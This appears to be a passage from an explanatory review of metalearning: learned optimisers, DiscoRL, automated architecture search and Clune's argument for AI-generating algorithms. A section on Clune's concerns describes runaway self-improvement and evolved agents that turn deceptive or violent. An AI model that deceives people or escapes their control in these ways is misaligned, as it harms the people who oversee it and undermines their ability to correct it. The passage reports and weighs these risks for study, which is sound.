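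On 83 small test tasks, VeLO beat every optimiser for which Metz and colleagues had tuned only the learning rate. On about half of the tasks, Adam needed more than four times as many steps to match it. VeLO, run once per task without tuning, also beat the best of 1,000 settings of NAdamW, a relative of Adam, on more than 85% of the tasks.

VeLO did worse on tasks unlike those it was trained on. It underperformed on models with more than about 500 million weights and on runs longer than 200,000 steps. On a language model with eight billion weights, it was unstable and performed worse than an untuned standard optimiser. In one reinforcement learning test, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still. VeLO also needs the length of the run to be set in advance and performs badly if someone extends it, although developers often continue training a finished model.

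In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues tested VeLO on four larger tasks from MLCommons, a standard benchmark suite. They set target scores on both the training and held-out validation data, then counted how many each optimiser reached within a time limit. The other optimisers used default settings.

| Optimiser | Training targets reached | Validation targets reached | ImageNet validation accuracy |
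|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 69.9% |
| NAdamW | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 71.4% |
| VeLO | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 72.9% |
| VeLO, set for a run 25% shorter | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 73.2% |

VeLO thus did well on validation data but poorly at reducing the training loss, even though its outer loop had rewarded only the latter. Rezk and colleagues suggest that the good validation results came partly from VeLO's slowness, because it completed fewer steps in the time allowed and so stopped before overfitting. Even so, someone who wanted a good image classifier would have preferred VeLO in this test. Its results also depended on the run length it was given. With the full length, it reached the training target on a molecular dataset but missed the one on an advertising dataset, and with the shorter length it did the opposite.

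The two teams' results conflict even on individual tasks. In Metz and colleagues' MLCommons tests, VeLO matched or beat tuned Adam on five of six tasks, and the exception was the molecular dataset. In Rezk and colleagues' tests with a fixed number of steps, the molecular dataset was the only one of the four tasks on which VeLO had a lower training loss than Adam. Rezk and colleagues think Adam's default schedule may have been better than the tuned settings in the VeLO experiments. A learned optimiser's measured advantage can therefore depend on how well Adam is set up.

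### Smaller optimisers for larger models

Recent work has made outer training possible with far less computing. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained an optimiser in 4.5 hours on one graphics processor. They estimate that training VeLO took about ten times as much computing as training GPT-3. Celo2's practice tasks were four small image classification problems, with pictures reduced to 8 by 8 pixels. Celo2 then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than its practice networks, and did better than both VeLO and tuned AdamW.

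Celo2 was designed to learn less than its predecessor, *Celo* (2025), which learned a schedule for the step size as well as the update itself, and did not work on large tasks. Celo2's small network determines only the relative changes to the weights. A fixed formula rescales these changes to a standard size, and a person chooses the learning rate. In the tests, Moudgil and colleagues tried seven learning rates for Celo2 and for each hand-designed optimiser. Users therefore have to tune Celo2, whereas one of VeLO's main attractions was that it avoided tuning.

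Celo2 also applies Muon's hand-designed matrix adjustment to the weight changes that its small network outputs, and uses AdamW for weights that don't form a matrix. A version without these two additions still trained GPT-2 stably but had a higher loss, so some of Celo2's performance comes from human designs.

Moudgil and colleagues call Celo2 only "competitive" with Muon. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) improves the outer training with a method called ELO, and reports that the resulting version of Celo2 beats well-tuned AdamW on all the paper's tasks. On language modelling, this version is also "competitive" with Muon. ELO uses a hand-designed optimiser as an "expert" during outer training, and Muon was the best expert for Celo2.

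If Celo2 needed as many training steps as Muon, developers would have little reason to switch, because each step would take longer and training would be slower overall. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* found that Muon's matrix procedure is already slow, and Celo2 has to run a similar procedure and also run a small network for every weight.

Developers adopt new optimisers when the gain looks large enough. For example, the developers of the Kimi K2 models have used Muon, according to *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). No developer of a leading language model is known to have reported using a learned optimiser. Moudgil and colleagues acknowledge that practical use has been limited, but hope their own learned optimiser will eventually become suitable for such models.

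### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

In ordinary training, an optimiser receives the gradient of a known loss. A reinforcement learning rule must also infer from the rewards which actions were good. It usually relies on a value function, which predicts future reward. Suppose a move earns nothing immediately but leads to a position with a predicted value of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, a standard rule moves the value of the earlier position towards 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Using a later prediction to correct an earlier one is called bootstrapping. Researchers invented both the value function and this update formula.

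In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* introduced Learned Policy Gradient, a method that learned what an agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions. At the time, it was an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to value functions. Some of the same researchers at DeepMind later applied the idea to much harder environments and called the result DiscoRL. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) summarises the work, which appeared in *Nature*.

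A DiscoRL agent outputs a probability for each action, π, and two lists of numbers, y and z, with no assigned meaning. The numbers in y depend on the agent's situation, and those in z also depend on the action. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a blog summary of the *Nature* article, explains how these become an update rule. A second network, the meta-network, reads a short stretch of the agent's experience backwards, from the last step to the first. Its inputs are the agent's outputs, the rewards and a signal for the end of an episode. It produces a target for each output, written π̂, ŷ and ẑ, and gradient descent changes the agent's weights to reduce

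D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux.

D measures how far an output is from its target, like the Kullback–Leibler divergence in Doc-to-LoRA's loss. L_aux covers two more conventional outputs, including a prediction of each action's value.

For example, if the agent gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each and the targets are 0.7 and 0.3, the update makes "left" more likely. Because the meta-network processes the stretch backwards, a reward at the end can influence the targets for earlier actions. The numbers in y also acquire their meaning through targets. If the meta-network learns to set a high target for one of them shortly before large rewards, the agent learns to raise that number when a reward is near. The meta-network can then use the number to evaluate actions before the reward arrives.

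At first the meta-network's weights, η (eta), are random, and so is the update rule. To improve it, Oh and colleagues ran a large population of agents, each in its own environment and all learning from the same meta-network. The outer loop estimates how η affects the agents' total reward J with the chain rule:

∇_η J ≈ average of (∇_η θ)(∇_θ J).

The factor ∇_θ J measures how the reward changes with an agent's weights, while ∇_η θ measures how those weights would differ if the rule were slightly different. MAML's calculation has the same structure, with the starting weights in place of η. Averaging over the population favours rules that work in many environments. The calculation goes back through only a limited window of updates, so DiscoRL could also undervalue a rule's long-term effects.

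### What DiscoRL achieved

Oh and colleagues discovered their first rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari video games. New agents trained with it reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on those games, higher than agents trained with any published hand-designed rule. Scores on this benchmark are normally scaled so that random play counts as 0 and a human tester's score as 1. The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, so a few extreme games can't dominate it. For example, the scores 0, 2, 4 and 100 have an interquartile mean of 3 and an ordinary average of 26.5.

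The outer loop had selected the rule on these games, so results on other games are better evidence of a general method. Disco57 beat the published methods it was compared with on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and was competitive on Crafter, a survival game. In NetHack, a complex dungeon game, it would have placed third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition, without extra rewards or subtasks designed for the game.

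A second rule, Disco103, was discovered using a larger collection of environments that added ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. It reached human level on Crafter, and on the puzzle game Sokoban it came close to MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system that plans ahead. Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban were not used to discover either rule, so the gains there suggest that more varied environments produce a more general rule.

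But the two discovery runs also differed in size. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* reports that Disco57 used 128 agents and 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours, while Disco103 used 206 agents and 2,048 cores for 60 hours. Disco103 used almost twice as many core-hours, so the comparison can't show how much of its advantage came from variety rather than additional computing.

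Disco57 took about 90 core-months in total, far less than VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months, though the chips may not be directly comparable. The best Atari rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, as many as in three ordinary full-length experiments. A researcher developing a new rule by hand could easily run that many experiments on each game.

The discovered predictions do more than reproduce a value function. They often rise sharply before large rewards and contain information about how undecided the agent will soon be between its actions. Changing later predictions changes the targets for earlier steps, so the meta-network has learned a form of bootstrapping without being given the formula.

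People still designed the agent's architecture, including its conventional value prediction, and decided that it should learn by moving its outputs towards targets. They also chose total reward as the outer objective, designed the procedure for improving the meta-network and picked the environments. Most of the evidence comes from games with a fixed list of possible actions, so it isn't known whether DiscoRL would work as well for robots, whose movements vary continuously.

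### Why reinforcement learning may be easier to improve

DiscoRL probably fared better than learned optimisers partly because the human designs it had to beat were weaker. For a known loss, the gradient already gives the direction to move each weight, and Adam and Muon turn it into good steps with little computation. Reinforcement learning leaves more of the update rule to discover, including what to predict. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, point out that researchers often adapt reinforcement learning rules from other kinds of learning, even though these rules suit it poorly.

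VeLO and DiscoRL also differ in how much computation they need. A learned optimiser such as VeLO makes a calculation for every weight at every step, so a model with a billion weights needs a billion calculations per step. Metz and colleagues therefore had to keep VeLO's per-weight network tiny, because otherwise a simpler optimiser could take more steps in the same time. DiscoRL's meta-network takes the agent's outputs as input, not its weights, so its computation need not grow with the size of the agent. Oh and colleagues report that the rule also works for agents with many more weights than those used to discover it.

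No experiment has tested these explanations against each other, and the two kinds of method have faced different standards. To succeed, learned optimisers would have to replace Adam or Muon for training the largest models, whereas DiscoRL has so far had to win on research benchmarks. VeLO also won on its developers' benchmark, but its advantage shrank when an outside team chose the tests. Oh and colleagues have released their code and Disco103's weights, so other researchers can now test DiscoRL on tasks they choose themselves.

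## Automated search for architectures

DiscoRL replaced a hand-made update rule, but people still designed the architecture of its agents. Architecture search automates that design too. It fits the two-loop definition of metalearning, with the architecture as ω. But most searches use only one task, so they are closer to hyperparameter tuning.

A search needs a space of candidate designs, a way of proposing candidates and a way of judging them. Even a small space can take a long time to explore completely. For example, a block with four points in a row, in which every point sends information to every later one, has six connections. If each connection can be any of five operations, such as a 3-by-3 convolution or no connection at all, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible blocks. At one hour of training each, a single graphics processor would need 1.8 years to try them all. A fifth point raises the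 number of connections to ten and the number of blocks to 9.8 million, which would take over 1,100 years.

### Cheaper ways to judge a design

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google started the modern work on architecture search with a paper presented in 2017. A recurrent network, called the controller, generated a design one choice at a time, including the height, width and number of filters in each layer. Zoph and Le trained each resulting network and used its accuracy on held-out images as the controller's reward. Reinforcement learning then made the controller more likely to repeat the choices that had produced the more accurate networks.

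The best network in "Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning" had an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, 0.09 percentage points lower than a similar hand-designed network, and it ran slightly faster. The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time. Google's follow-up paper reported that this took 28 days on 800 processors, or 22,400 processor-days. The follow-up searched for one or two small blocks on CIFAR-10 and stacked copies of them into an ImageNet classifier. That classifier was more accurate than the best hand-designed networks and needed 28% less computation.

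Evolution is another way to propose candidates. It keeps a population of designs, makes a small random change to one, trains the result and discards a weaker or older design. In comparisons on image tasks, evolution and reinforcement learning did about equally well, and both were only slightly better than choosing designs at random.

Training each candidate takes most of the computation in a search, however the candidates are proposed. Weight sharing removes the need to train each one separately. ENAS, from 2018, trains one large network that contains every candidate as a part. If two candidates use the same convolution in the same place, they share its weights, so training one also partly trains the other. ENAS needed about a thousandth of the processor time of earlier searches, and its best network had an error rate of 2.89%.

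DARTS, from the same year, lets each connection compute a mix of operations, such as 0.6 times a convolution plus 0.4 times an average of neighbouring pixels. Gradient descent adjusts these shares, and at the end DARTS keeps the operations with the largest ones. Gradient descent can therefore choose part of an architecture, as long as people have listed the options in advance.

### SMASH and misleading rankings

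In 2017, Andrew Brock and colleagues used a hypernetwork to avoid training each candidate architecture. Their method, SMASH, trains the hypernetwork on random architectures, much as Knyazev and colleagues later trained GHN-2. SMASH then generates weights for many more random architectures, compares their errors on held-out images and trains only the best one normally. The first graph hypernetwork, the predecessor of GHN-2, had the same purpose.

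SMASH reached an error rate of 4.03% on CIFAR-10. This was worse than Zoph and Le's result, but SMASH needed roughly two training runs, one for the hypernetwork and one for the chosen network, instead of thousands.

The generated weights can perform poorly as long as they rank the candidate designs correctly. Suppose normal training would give design A an error rate of 5% and design B 4%. If the generated weights add 15 percentage points to both, B still ranks first. If they add 15 points to A and 21 to B, the error rates become 20% and 25%, and the search discards the better design. The ranking is therefore least reliable among candidates of similar quality, which are the ones a search has to choose between at the end.

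Brock and colleagues found that SMASH's scores correlated with accuracy after normal training, but the correlation disappeared when they made the hypernetwork much smaller. Unfamiliar designs are also at a disadvantage. With GHN-2's weights, a small vision transformer did little better than guessing, so a search that relied on them would have rejected transformers for images. Weight sharing has similar problems. DARTS sometimes fills a network with connections that pass their input on unchanged, probably because these work immediately, while convolutions must first be trained.

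### Random search in the same space

Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested how much the clever part of a search contributes in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019). They used DARTS's space and shared weights, but picked the candidates at random. The chosen networks had an average error rate of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.76% for DARTS and 2.89% for ENAS's best network. On Penn Treebank, a standard set of newspaper text, random search did slightly better than both. Its best network had a perplexity of 55.5, against 55.7 for DARTS and 55.8 for ENAS. (Perplexity measures a language model's uncertainty about the next word, and lower is better.)

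Random search can do this well only if good designs are common in the space. People had made them common by requiring the network to consist of repeated blocks and by filling the list of operations with kinds of convolution that already worked well in hand-designed networks. The search then chose among variations on their ideas. The random baseline in the DARTS paper had an error rate of 3.29%, lower than the 3.65% achieved by Zoph and Le's search, which used far more computation. Newer training methods also helped the baseline.

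Despite this result, a good search method would have more to contribute in a wider space, where most designs fail and random choice would do badly. But a wider space also takes more trials to explore, which is why people had narrowed the search.

### ASI-Arch

A language model can write the code for a new architecture, so nobody has to list the options in advance. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (July 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system built by a team in Shanghai that does this for linear attention. Its search started from DeltaNet, a linear transformer that uses the memory correction proposed by Schlag and colleagues.

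A later version of the paper, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), explains the procedure. A language model receives one of the ten best designs so far, four other good ones and some relevant findings from the research literature. It then writes a modified design. Other parts of the system check the code, train a model with 20 million weights and analyse the results for the next round. The score that ranks the designs is

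⅓ [ σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement on benchmarks) + judge ],

where σ is a function that limits the effect of very large improvements, and "judge" is a mark that a language model gives for qualities such as novelty and elegance. A third of the score therefore doesn't measure performance directly.

ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments, and 1,350 of the designs passed its first filter by beating DeltaNet. The team tested about 150 of them with 340 million weights and reported that 105 beat the existing designs. (The first version of the paper counted 106.) The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, half of them for the small experiments. Finally, the team trained five designs with 1.3 billion weights on 15 billion tokens. These are average accuracies in per cent:

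| Architecture | Eight tests used during the search | Six new tests | All 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| ASI-Arch, best of five | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| ASI-Arch, worst of five | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 |

The five designs outscored DeltaNet by 0.56 points on average. The best gained 0.97 points, nearly three times the 0.34 gained by Mamba2, a hand-designed rival, while the worst gained only 0.07. The best design gained 1.52 points on the tests that had guided the search but only 0.25 on the new ones.

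Differences this small could partly be due to chance. Gated DeltaNet is a later, hand-designed improvement on DeltaNet, yet it scored lower here. One of the new tests, QA4MRE, has only 120 questions, so Gated DeltaNet's five-point deficit on it comes from six answers. Xu and colleagues repeated a shorter version of the search twice and got similar results, but they don't report training the five final designs more than once. Single runs can mislead. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) describes a design that led its baseline at all 30 checkpoints, but the lead depended on the random seed. Chance is unlikely to explain all of ASI-Arch's gains, however, because all five designs also predicted Wikipedia text better than DeltaNet, with perplexities between 15.77 and 16.65 compared with 17.00.

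The comparison also trains every architecture on the same number of tokens rather than for the same amount of time. ASI-Arch's designs mostly add extra processing paths to DeltaNet, with learned gates that decide how much each path contributes. The five designs trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. DeltaNet could have processed 18 to 22 billion tokens in the time they needed for 15 billion. Muon likewise beat AdamW on equal data but not always on equal time. Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) concede in *ASI-Evolve* that the system can't guarantee fast designs. Their paper is not independent support, since it comes from the same group and prints the same table of results. However, it gives the training as 100 billion tokens instead of 15 billion.

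A design's score in a small model also did not reliably predict its score in a larger one. Of the 105 successful designs, the one with the highest test score at 20 million weights ranked in the lower half at 340 million. The best one at 340 million had beaten Gated DeltaNet by only 0.43 points at the smaller size. Some of this disagreement is expected, because the list includes only designs that had passed both stages.

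### The comparison with AlphaGo

AlphaGo is the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in a public match in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game surprised experts and became a symbol of machine originality. The abstract of the first ASI-Arch paper compared the new architectures to that move and called the system "the first demonstration of Artificial Superintelligence for AI research". The evidence didn't support this, because ASI-Arch made small models only slightly better and made them considerably slower. The later version of the paper dropped both the original title and the claim of superintelligence.

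The first abstract also included the claim of a scaling law for scientific discovery, because the number of successful designs grew in proportion to the number of experiments. Any search with a constant success rate produces the same pattern. The count does not show whether the best design keeps improving, and many of the 105 designs are close variants of one another.

ASI-Arch also produced few original ideas. The team had given it about 150 findings from 100 research papers on linear attention. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify where the ideas in each design came from. In the 105 successful designs, 48.6% of the ideas came from the papers, 44.8% came from the system's earlier experiments and 6.6% were original. In the other designs, 10.4% were original. This classification is rough, but it suggests that Li and Talwalkar's criticism still applies in a new form. Although people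 no longer list the allowed operations, their published ideas still determine much of what the system tries.

*LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) also reports that language models often propose designs from a narrow set of patterns in their training data and have trouble writing complex architectures that work. To address this, it has a conventional algorithm decide the general direction of each change and a language model fill in the details. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model first finds a good design, the system splits it into parts with several alternatives for each, and a conventional search then looks for the best combination.

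### Stronger results in 2026

Two searches connected with Meta tested small models and enlarged the best designs. *Composer* (Acun and colleagues, 2026) searched for combinations of different kinds of layer and reports lower loss than Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, at sizes from 350 million to 8 billion weights. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 language-model agents 24 hours for a similar search. The resulting 14 architectures beat both Llama 3.2 and Composer's designs at one billion weights. But Llama 3.2 dates from 2024, so it is not a very demanding baseline.

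Liu, An and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*. They used 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra, each with a profile of a different scientific field, such as adaptive filtering. The copies took turns proposing changes to Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a recent hand-designed architecture. In 80 rounds they produced 63 designs that the team could train and test at 150 million weights. Each design had to take less than 1.2 times as long as GDN2 per training step, and slower architectures received fewer tokens to keep total computation equal.

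The winner, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), adds a vector b to the memory matrix W, so that a query q returns Wq + b instead of Wq. When a new value arrives, b corrects part of the error first and W corrects the rest. In a simplified example, W and b start at zero and the value 10 arrives with the key (1, 0). If b corrects half of the error, b becomes 5 and W becomes (5, 0). The query (1, 0) then returns 10, and the unused key (0, 1) returns 5 instead of 0, which is a better first guess if the values in a text tend to be similar.

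Liu and colleagues then trained CFDN and three hand-designed architectures with 1.3 billion weights:

| Architecture | Tokens (billions) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Common-sense questions | Finding hidden items | Retrieval from real texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 100.0 | 16.27 | 53.7% | 55.0% | 33.2% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 99.2 | 16.05 | 53.9% | 59.1% | 32.5% |
| GDN2 | 87.2 | 16.05 | 52.7% | 66.9% | 32.5% |
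| CFDN | 87.2 | 15.74 | 54.5% | 67.3% | 33.4% |

CFDN came first in every column, using no more computation than the others. This is better evidence than ASI-Arch's, but the leads are again small. CFDN is 1.9 points ahead of GDN2 on common-sense questions but only 0.6 ahead of Kimi Delta Attention, and on real texts it leads Gated DeltaNet by 0.2. All the architectures used the same optimiser settings, which may suit some better than others. *ArchSpace* (2026) found that training settings tuned for one architecture brought large gains when reused for another.

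The result also depended on how candidates were judged. On the quick retrieval test used in the search, CFDN scored 50.0% and GDN2 28.9%, but on the full test at the same size, they scored 29.8% and 25.8%. When Liu and colleagues ran another search that judged candidates only on text prediction, the winner was much better at predicting the last words of stories but worse at retrieval and common-sense questions.

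CFDN's central idea also has a human source, since the agent that introduced the vector built on a published design with a similar one. Other agents changed how the vector works. One reversed the order of the updates after an earlier version had improved text prediction but made retrieval worse. The reversal was a sensible response to that experiment, and it was not on any list of allowed operations.

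### Use in leading models

No developer of a leading language model is known to have reported that automated search produced its model's overall architecture. Several companies keep their architectures secret, so some may have used search without reporting it. Widely used models already include hand-designed relatives of the architectures in these experiments, such as the Gated DeltaNet layers in Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

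Automated search has had more success with smaller jobs. It helped design MobileNetV3, Google's image network for phones. Nvidia used it to replace individual layers of Meta's Llama models with ones that need less computation, which produced some of its Llama Nemotron models. In 2017 a Google team that included Zoph and Le searched for better nonlinear functions and found Swish, which multiplies x by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with x. Many language models now use a version of it, though other researchers had already proposed the same function without a search.

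## The argument that machine-designed learners will reach general intelligence

Researchers have used automated search to find starting weights, update rules and layers, but people designed the rest of each system. In a 2019 paper on AI-generating algorithms, or AI-GAs, Clune argues that machines could design nearly the whole system. He contrasts this with the "manual path", in which people invent the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then assemble them.

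Clune thinks researchers rarely acknowledge how hard it will be to combine the components. A component that helps in one combination may do harm in another, and many components are networks that nobody fully understands. Fifty components, fewer than he lists, form 1,225 pairs that could interfere with each other. If each came in only two versions, there would be about 10¹⁵ complete designs. The most ambitious combinations he knew of had around six to thirteen components. Science also tends to reward small teams that publish a few papers a year, while combining everything might take a huge team many years, like the Apollo programme.

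His alternative has three "pillars": learned architectures, learned learning algorithms, and machine-generated training environments. For architectures, he points to animal brains, whose many specialised parts are wired together in ways that would be daunting to design by hand.

For learning algorithms, Clune relies on methods such as MAML and RL², but he also considers how the learner's network should be built. He helped to develop a network that, unlike RL², can store experience in its weights. Each connection has one part that the outer loop sets and another that changes with the activity of the neurons it joins. In related designs, some neurons switch learning on or off in different parts of the network, which helps to keep a new task from overwriting what the network learned from earlier ones. One such system, ANML, learned 600 tasks in sequence.

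The environments matter because a learner can only acquire skills that its tasks require. Practicing Go will not teach an agent to drive or write poetry. Clune considered this pillar the hardest and least studied.

People would still choose some ingredients of an AI-GA, such as the kinds of neuron and the outer loop's method, which could be gradient descent instead of simulated evolution. Clune bets that they would have to discover fewer such ingredients than the manual path requires. The outer loop can be very inefficient, as evolution was, provided that the learner it produces can learn new tasks quickly.

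### Five premises

Clune doesn't lay out his case as a formal argument, but it depends on five premises:

1. Learned designs come to beat hand-made ones, even when the thing to be designed is a learner.
2. The space of designs that the machine searches contains a general learner.
3. A search can find that learner with an affordable amount of computation.
4. A machine can generate suitable training tasks.
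5. All of this happens before people build general intelligence by hand.

The last premise matters only for the claim that AI-GAs will reach general intelligence first. That claim needs all five premises, so modest doubts about each add up. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the claim only a 33% chance.

Clune thinks AI-GAs are more likely than the manual path to produce general intelligence first, but he is highly uncertain. He expected hand-designed systems to be better and more useful in the near to medium term because they need less computation. He writes that he would be much more confident in AI-GAs if vastly more computation became available overnight. He also argues, more persuasively, that even a 1% to 5% chance of AI-GAs getting there first would justify a matching share of research effort. In 2019, the approach received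 far less attention than the manual path.

Clune says that if people found that intelligence needs only a few simple building blocks, this would count in favour of AI-GAs, because the search for such blocks is what he means by the approach. This makes the argument harder to test, since a short learning algorithm written by a person could then support either side. To keep the argument testable, we have to ask who or what designed the learning procedure, however simple it is.

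### The dangers Clune saw

Clune considered AI-GAs more dangerous than the manual path. They are meant to start a runaway process that produces something more intelligent than people. Adding one more ingredient or somewhat more computation might turn a disappointing system into a powerful one, and the team might not realise until afterwards. He thought this was unlikely to happen soon and expected signs of progress beforehand, but he did not rule out a sudden jump.

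People would also have less control over the system's values. If simulated agents compete to survive as animals do, the process may favour deceptive or violent ones, and researchers could create such incentives without noticing. If harsh competition were the quickest method, or people believed it was, some organisations would be tempted to use it.

Clune worries that a machine-designed system would be harder to understand than one people build piece by piece, though he concedes that ordinary networks are already so opaque that the difference may not matter much. DiscoRL supports his worry to some extent, since its developers had to run experiments to find out what its predictions meant.

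He also raises the possibility that a simulation copying evolution would contain creatures that feel pain, since animals suffered enormously as they evolved. He asks whether researchers should avoid such methods even if they work best.

Clune published the idea anyway because he thinks technology does more good than harm, though he accepts that this one could be an exception. He also doubts that society would leave the fastest route to general intelligence unexplored, and thinks people can prepare better if they know about it. He calls for safety research specific to AI-GAs, preferably by the people who build them.

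### Where hypernetworks fit

Clune's case rests mainly on metalearning, and hypernetworks have only a supporting role. A hypernetwork can speed up architecture search, as SMASH did, or replace the inner loop. In *Automating AI Research*, Kirsch (2025) classifies hypernetworks as a variant of fast weight programmers, one of several forms a learned inner loop can take. Other forms include gradient descent with a learned loss and networks that learn in their activations.

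The success of hypernetworks at writing adapters therefore gives little support to the larger argument. Doc-to-LoRA could become perfectly accurate without any machine having discovered a better way to learn. An AI-GA could also use another kind of inner loop if hypernetworks failed completely.

### Self-improvement as the core of the argument

Kirsch's doctoral thesis, which Schmidhuber supervised, goes further than Clune does. It treats an AI's ability to improve itself, including its learning algorithm, as the core of general intelligence. An AI that lacked this ability would always be limited by what human researchers could do, so it would hardly be general. If it could improve itself, it might need nothing else from people, because it could discover its other abilities on its own.

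This makes self-improvement part of the definition of general intelligence, which is hard to accept. People are the usual standard of general intelligence, yet they can't rewrite the learning rules of their own brains, while DiscoRL can improve learning rules but do nothing else. The argument is more convincing as a prediction that a system would first become good enough at AI research, then develop the abilities it still lacked.

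Kirsch also notes that most metalearning produces learners that are quick only on tasks like the ones they trained on. Kirsch uses the term "general-purpose metalearning" for the aim of producing learning algorithms that also work on very different problems, as they must to replace the algorithms people write.

Even then, a person has to design the outer loop. Another loop could learn that one, but a person would have to design the new loop, and so on. Kirsch tried to escape this regress with a network that changes its own weights. A simple scheduler gives more running time to versions that earn more reward, but doesn't determine how they change. Starting from random weights, the network found the better of two slot machines after about 40 changes, which was no faster than making random changes and keeping the best. It beat random changes at balancing a pole on a cart, though the best version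 kept the pole up for only about 100 steps. The system then settled on a fixed solution, and Kirsch doesn't claim it improved in an open-ended way. The thesis ends by proposing language models as automated researchers.

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) draws a narrower conclusion from DiscoRL. It suggests that automated methods may in future lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms, if they make good use of more data and computation. This supports one of the three pillars but does not forecast general intelligence. These views also come from connected groups, since Clune and David Silver, one of DiscoRL's developers, both sat on Kirsch's thesis committee.

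### Whether learned designs beat hand-made ones

Computer vision is Clune's clearest example. Early researchers tried to program vision directly, with poor results. Later researchers wrote feature detectors by hand and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. One such detector, HOG, counts the directions of the edges in each part of a picture. From about 2012, there was enough data and computing power for networks to learn the features as well. These fully learned systems performed better and adapted more easily to new tasks. Clune saw the same shift in speech recognition and translation, and expected it to happen in the design of learning systems too.

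This history supports his premise less than it seems to. The networks of 2012 learned their features, but people designed how they learned, including the convolutional layers and the use of gradient descent. People also designed the transformer and the standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The history shows that learned knowledge of the world beats hand-written knowledge, but learned ways of learning might not beat hand-designed ones.

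Automated design may suit learning algorithms less well than image classifiers. It is most useful for things that are quick to test and too complicated for people to write. An image classifier meets both conditions, because it runs in a fraction of a second and has to recognise a truck of any colour from any angle. A learning algorithm may take weeks to test, and the good ones so far rest on a few principles that people can understand. Aircraft design is a weak parallel. Early designers did not use selective breeding to design wings, although evolution had produced flight through selection, but they also had no equivalent of the automated search that machine learning already uses to set its weights.

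Both sides can appeal to "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that simple, general methods that can exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Clune cites him because an AI-GA could use as much computation as anyone could provide. But people wrote the search and learning methods that won in Sutton's examples, such as chess, Go and speech recognition. The essay is a good argument against building human knowledge of chess, such as the value of a queen, into a chess program. It supports AI-GAs only if human ideas about how to learn are also a handicap. They may be, since an update rule also contains its designer's guesses, but Sutton's examples don't test whether they are.

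A better reply is that people did not write every learning algorithm now in use. Nobody programmed in-context learning, which came from training models on text. If it counts as a learning algorithm, gradient descent has already produced an important one.

How strongly in-context learning supports Clune's premise depends on how much a model can learn this way. A sceptic would say that a prompt mostly lets a model recombine what its weights already contain. Someone who learns linear algebra builds each new concept on earlier ones, and a model may need lasting changes to its weights to do the same. But the model could write notes to an external memory and consult them later, much as people use paper. If notes are enough, in-context learning is strong evidence for the premise. If they aren't, the most widely used learned learner lacks something that general intelligence requires, and the best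 available remedies are still algorithms that people wrote.

#### The record since 2019

Reinforcement learning provides the most direct evidence. The Learned Policy Gradient of 2020 was learned only in toy environments, yet agents that used it could learn Atari games, which are far more complex. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, which introduced it, claims only "non-trivial performance" on those games. Kirsch's MetaGenRL, from the same year, learned a loss function for controlling simulated robots and other simple machines. It beat the hand-designed algorithms PPO and REINFORCE in most tests, but a version of DDPG, also hand-designed, did better in two of the three environments.

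As late as 2022, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* observed that searches with little built-in structure had not yet outperformed hand-made algorithms. Its own search was limited to a family of algorithms with theoretical guarantees, within which it learned a single function. The researchers then studied that function and wrote a compact formula based on it. Both the learned function and the formula matched or exceeded the best existing results in simulated control tasks. In 2025, DiscoRL outperformed the published hand-designed rules on Atari.

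In 2026 several groups had language models write the update rule as code. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) searches for rules while keeping the agent's architecture, the optimiser and the training loop fixed. *RLDiscover* (2026) starts from three established algorithms, PPO, SAC and DQN, and reports that its search improved all three. In some cases the improved program completed a task that the original had failed. Independent searches found similar changes, such as value targets that shift as training progresses, so these changes are probably not due to chance.

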